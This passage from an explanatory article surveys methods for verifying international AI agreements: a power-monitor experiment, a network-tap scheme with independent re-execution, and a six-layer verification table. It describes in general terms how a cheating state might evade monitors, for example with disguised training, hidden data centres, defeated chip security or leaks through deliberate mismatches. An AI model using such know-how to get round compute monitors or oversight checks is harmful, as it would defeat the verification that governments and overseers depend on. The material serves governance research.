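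A test with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.66 per cent of such training. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor with training that looks as much like the declared work as possible. The number of days matters because, on average, models fitted to one short recording flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

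The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and they did not include LoRA training diluted with ordinary inference, which had been the hardest to catch in earlier studies. Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe, so somebody would have to guard every probe in the operator's building.

Even a correct alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. A chip running an undeclared scientific program set off the monitor 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent cause.

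### Tapping the network

Cankaya proposes to watch the data that goes in and out of the servers. The proposal assumes that prover and verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that the verifier would steal the prover's weights if it could. It therefore avoids any digital chip that both sides have to trust. It works as follows:

1. The prover groups its servers so that they can communicate with the outside only over monitored links. The verifier puts network taps on those links, which are small devices that copy the traffic.
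2. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover an identical copy of whatever the tap sends. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap is not leaking anything.
3. The prover stores the traffic and keeps a record of what each part of it was, such as an answer to a user or a file download.
4. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover enters the matching traffic into a set of isolated computers inside its own facility.
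5. At least three groups of computers check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the AI work that supposedly produced it, and test whether that work was allowed. The prover trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

Both sides can inspect the fibre splitter. In its simplest form, it is two strands of glass fused together, with no electronics that could hide a back door.

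The GPUs sign nothing in this scheme, so the prover gains nothing by extracting their keys. The obvious target is now the tap, which is also in the prover's building. Cankaya considers it easier to defend because it does one simple job, the verifier can build it, and guards can watch its cables. A group could contain a few hundred GPUs, so 10,000 GPUs would need only a few dozen monitored groups.

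That arrangement suits inference, where a few hundred GPUs can answer users on their own. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs exchange gradients, so either the monitored group must be as big as the whole cluster or the taps must read the much faster links inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that tapping all communication between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chip. Taps on encrypted links would also be useless unless the prover shared the keys. NVIDIA is making such taps harder to use, since its Blackwell servers encrypt the links between GPUs to protect customers.

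### The cost of repeating the work exactly

Cankaya's plan requires the isolated computers to repeat the prover's work and get the same result, but rounding makes the results of AI chips differ slightly. If the verifier accepts small differences, a dishonest prover can try to hide something within the tolerance. If the verifier requires an exact match, the prover has to run its work in a way that can be repeated exactly.

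Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets identical results from different NVIDIA GPUs by fixing the order of the calculations and using 32-bit numbers. 32-bit arithmetic is much slower than 16-bit, so a prover that had to do all its work this way could far exceed Cankaya's 10 per cent limit on overhead. Repeating work on the same type of chip might avoid much of this slowdown, but the three groups of computers are supposed to differ so that one flaw or back door can't affect them all.

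Even the network traffic is hard to reproduce, because an ordinary operating system divides the same data into packets differently each time. The prover can use special networking software or store all the traffic, and storing it may be simpler. The isolated computers would still have to repeat the AI work.

When a result does not match, the verifier cannot immediately tell whether the cause was cheating by the prover, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or an error in the checking software. The checks would deter nobody if the parties could always blame a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to catalogue typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate the rest. They would also need to limit the number of faults allowed, because the verifier's computers could leak information one bit at a time through deliberate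 mismatches.

Several of the parts have commercial versions, and stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading. The combination has not had the adversarial testing that a treaty would need. Cankaya circulated the paper as a draft to attract corrections.

### Six ways to catch the same violation

Because each method has a weakness, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using several at once. Its lead author, Baker, also wrote the nuclear study. The paper describes six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. The layers would cover AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

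| Layer | How it would catch a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | The owner may defeat them, and replacing insecure chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Devices compare data between chips with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other measurements reveal undeclared work | Measurements are imprecise, and declared work still has to be repeated |
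| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers reveal violations | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

The first layer is the only one that depends on accurate reports from the owner's AI chips. Baker et al. keep it despite its problems because it gives the most precise view of the computation.

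If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and each failed independently of the others, all six would miss only one violation in 64. In practice, the layers would often fail together. A secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, and its chips would not send reports to anyone. If it also had a small staff chosen for their loyalty, the whistleblower programme and the interviews would probably miss the violation too.

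For this reason the RAND paper divides verification into four tasks: checking that declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that declared chips did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheater will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so adding another way to check declared work does little good if nobody is looking for hidden clusters.

Relying on people has some advantages, because large AI projects involve so many. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Whistleblowers could also expose attacks on the technical layers. To open thousands of chips, an owner would need technicians, any of whom might report it. The number of potential witnesses may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, although the RAND paper predicts that people will still build and maintain the data centres.

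The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could set them up relatively quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably evade the other three until researchers solve several open problems. These include recognising what a chip is running when its owner tries to disguise it, designing tamper-proof server enclosures, and detecting data engineered to pass a partial re-run.
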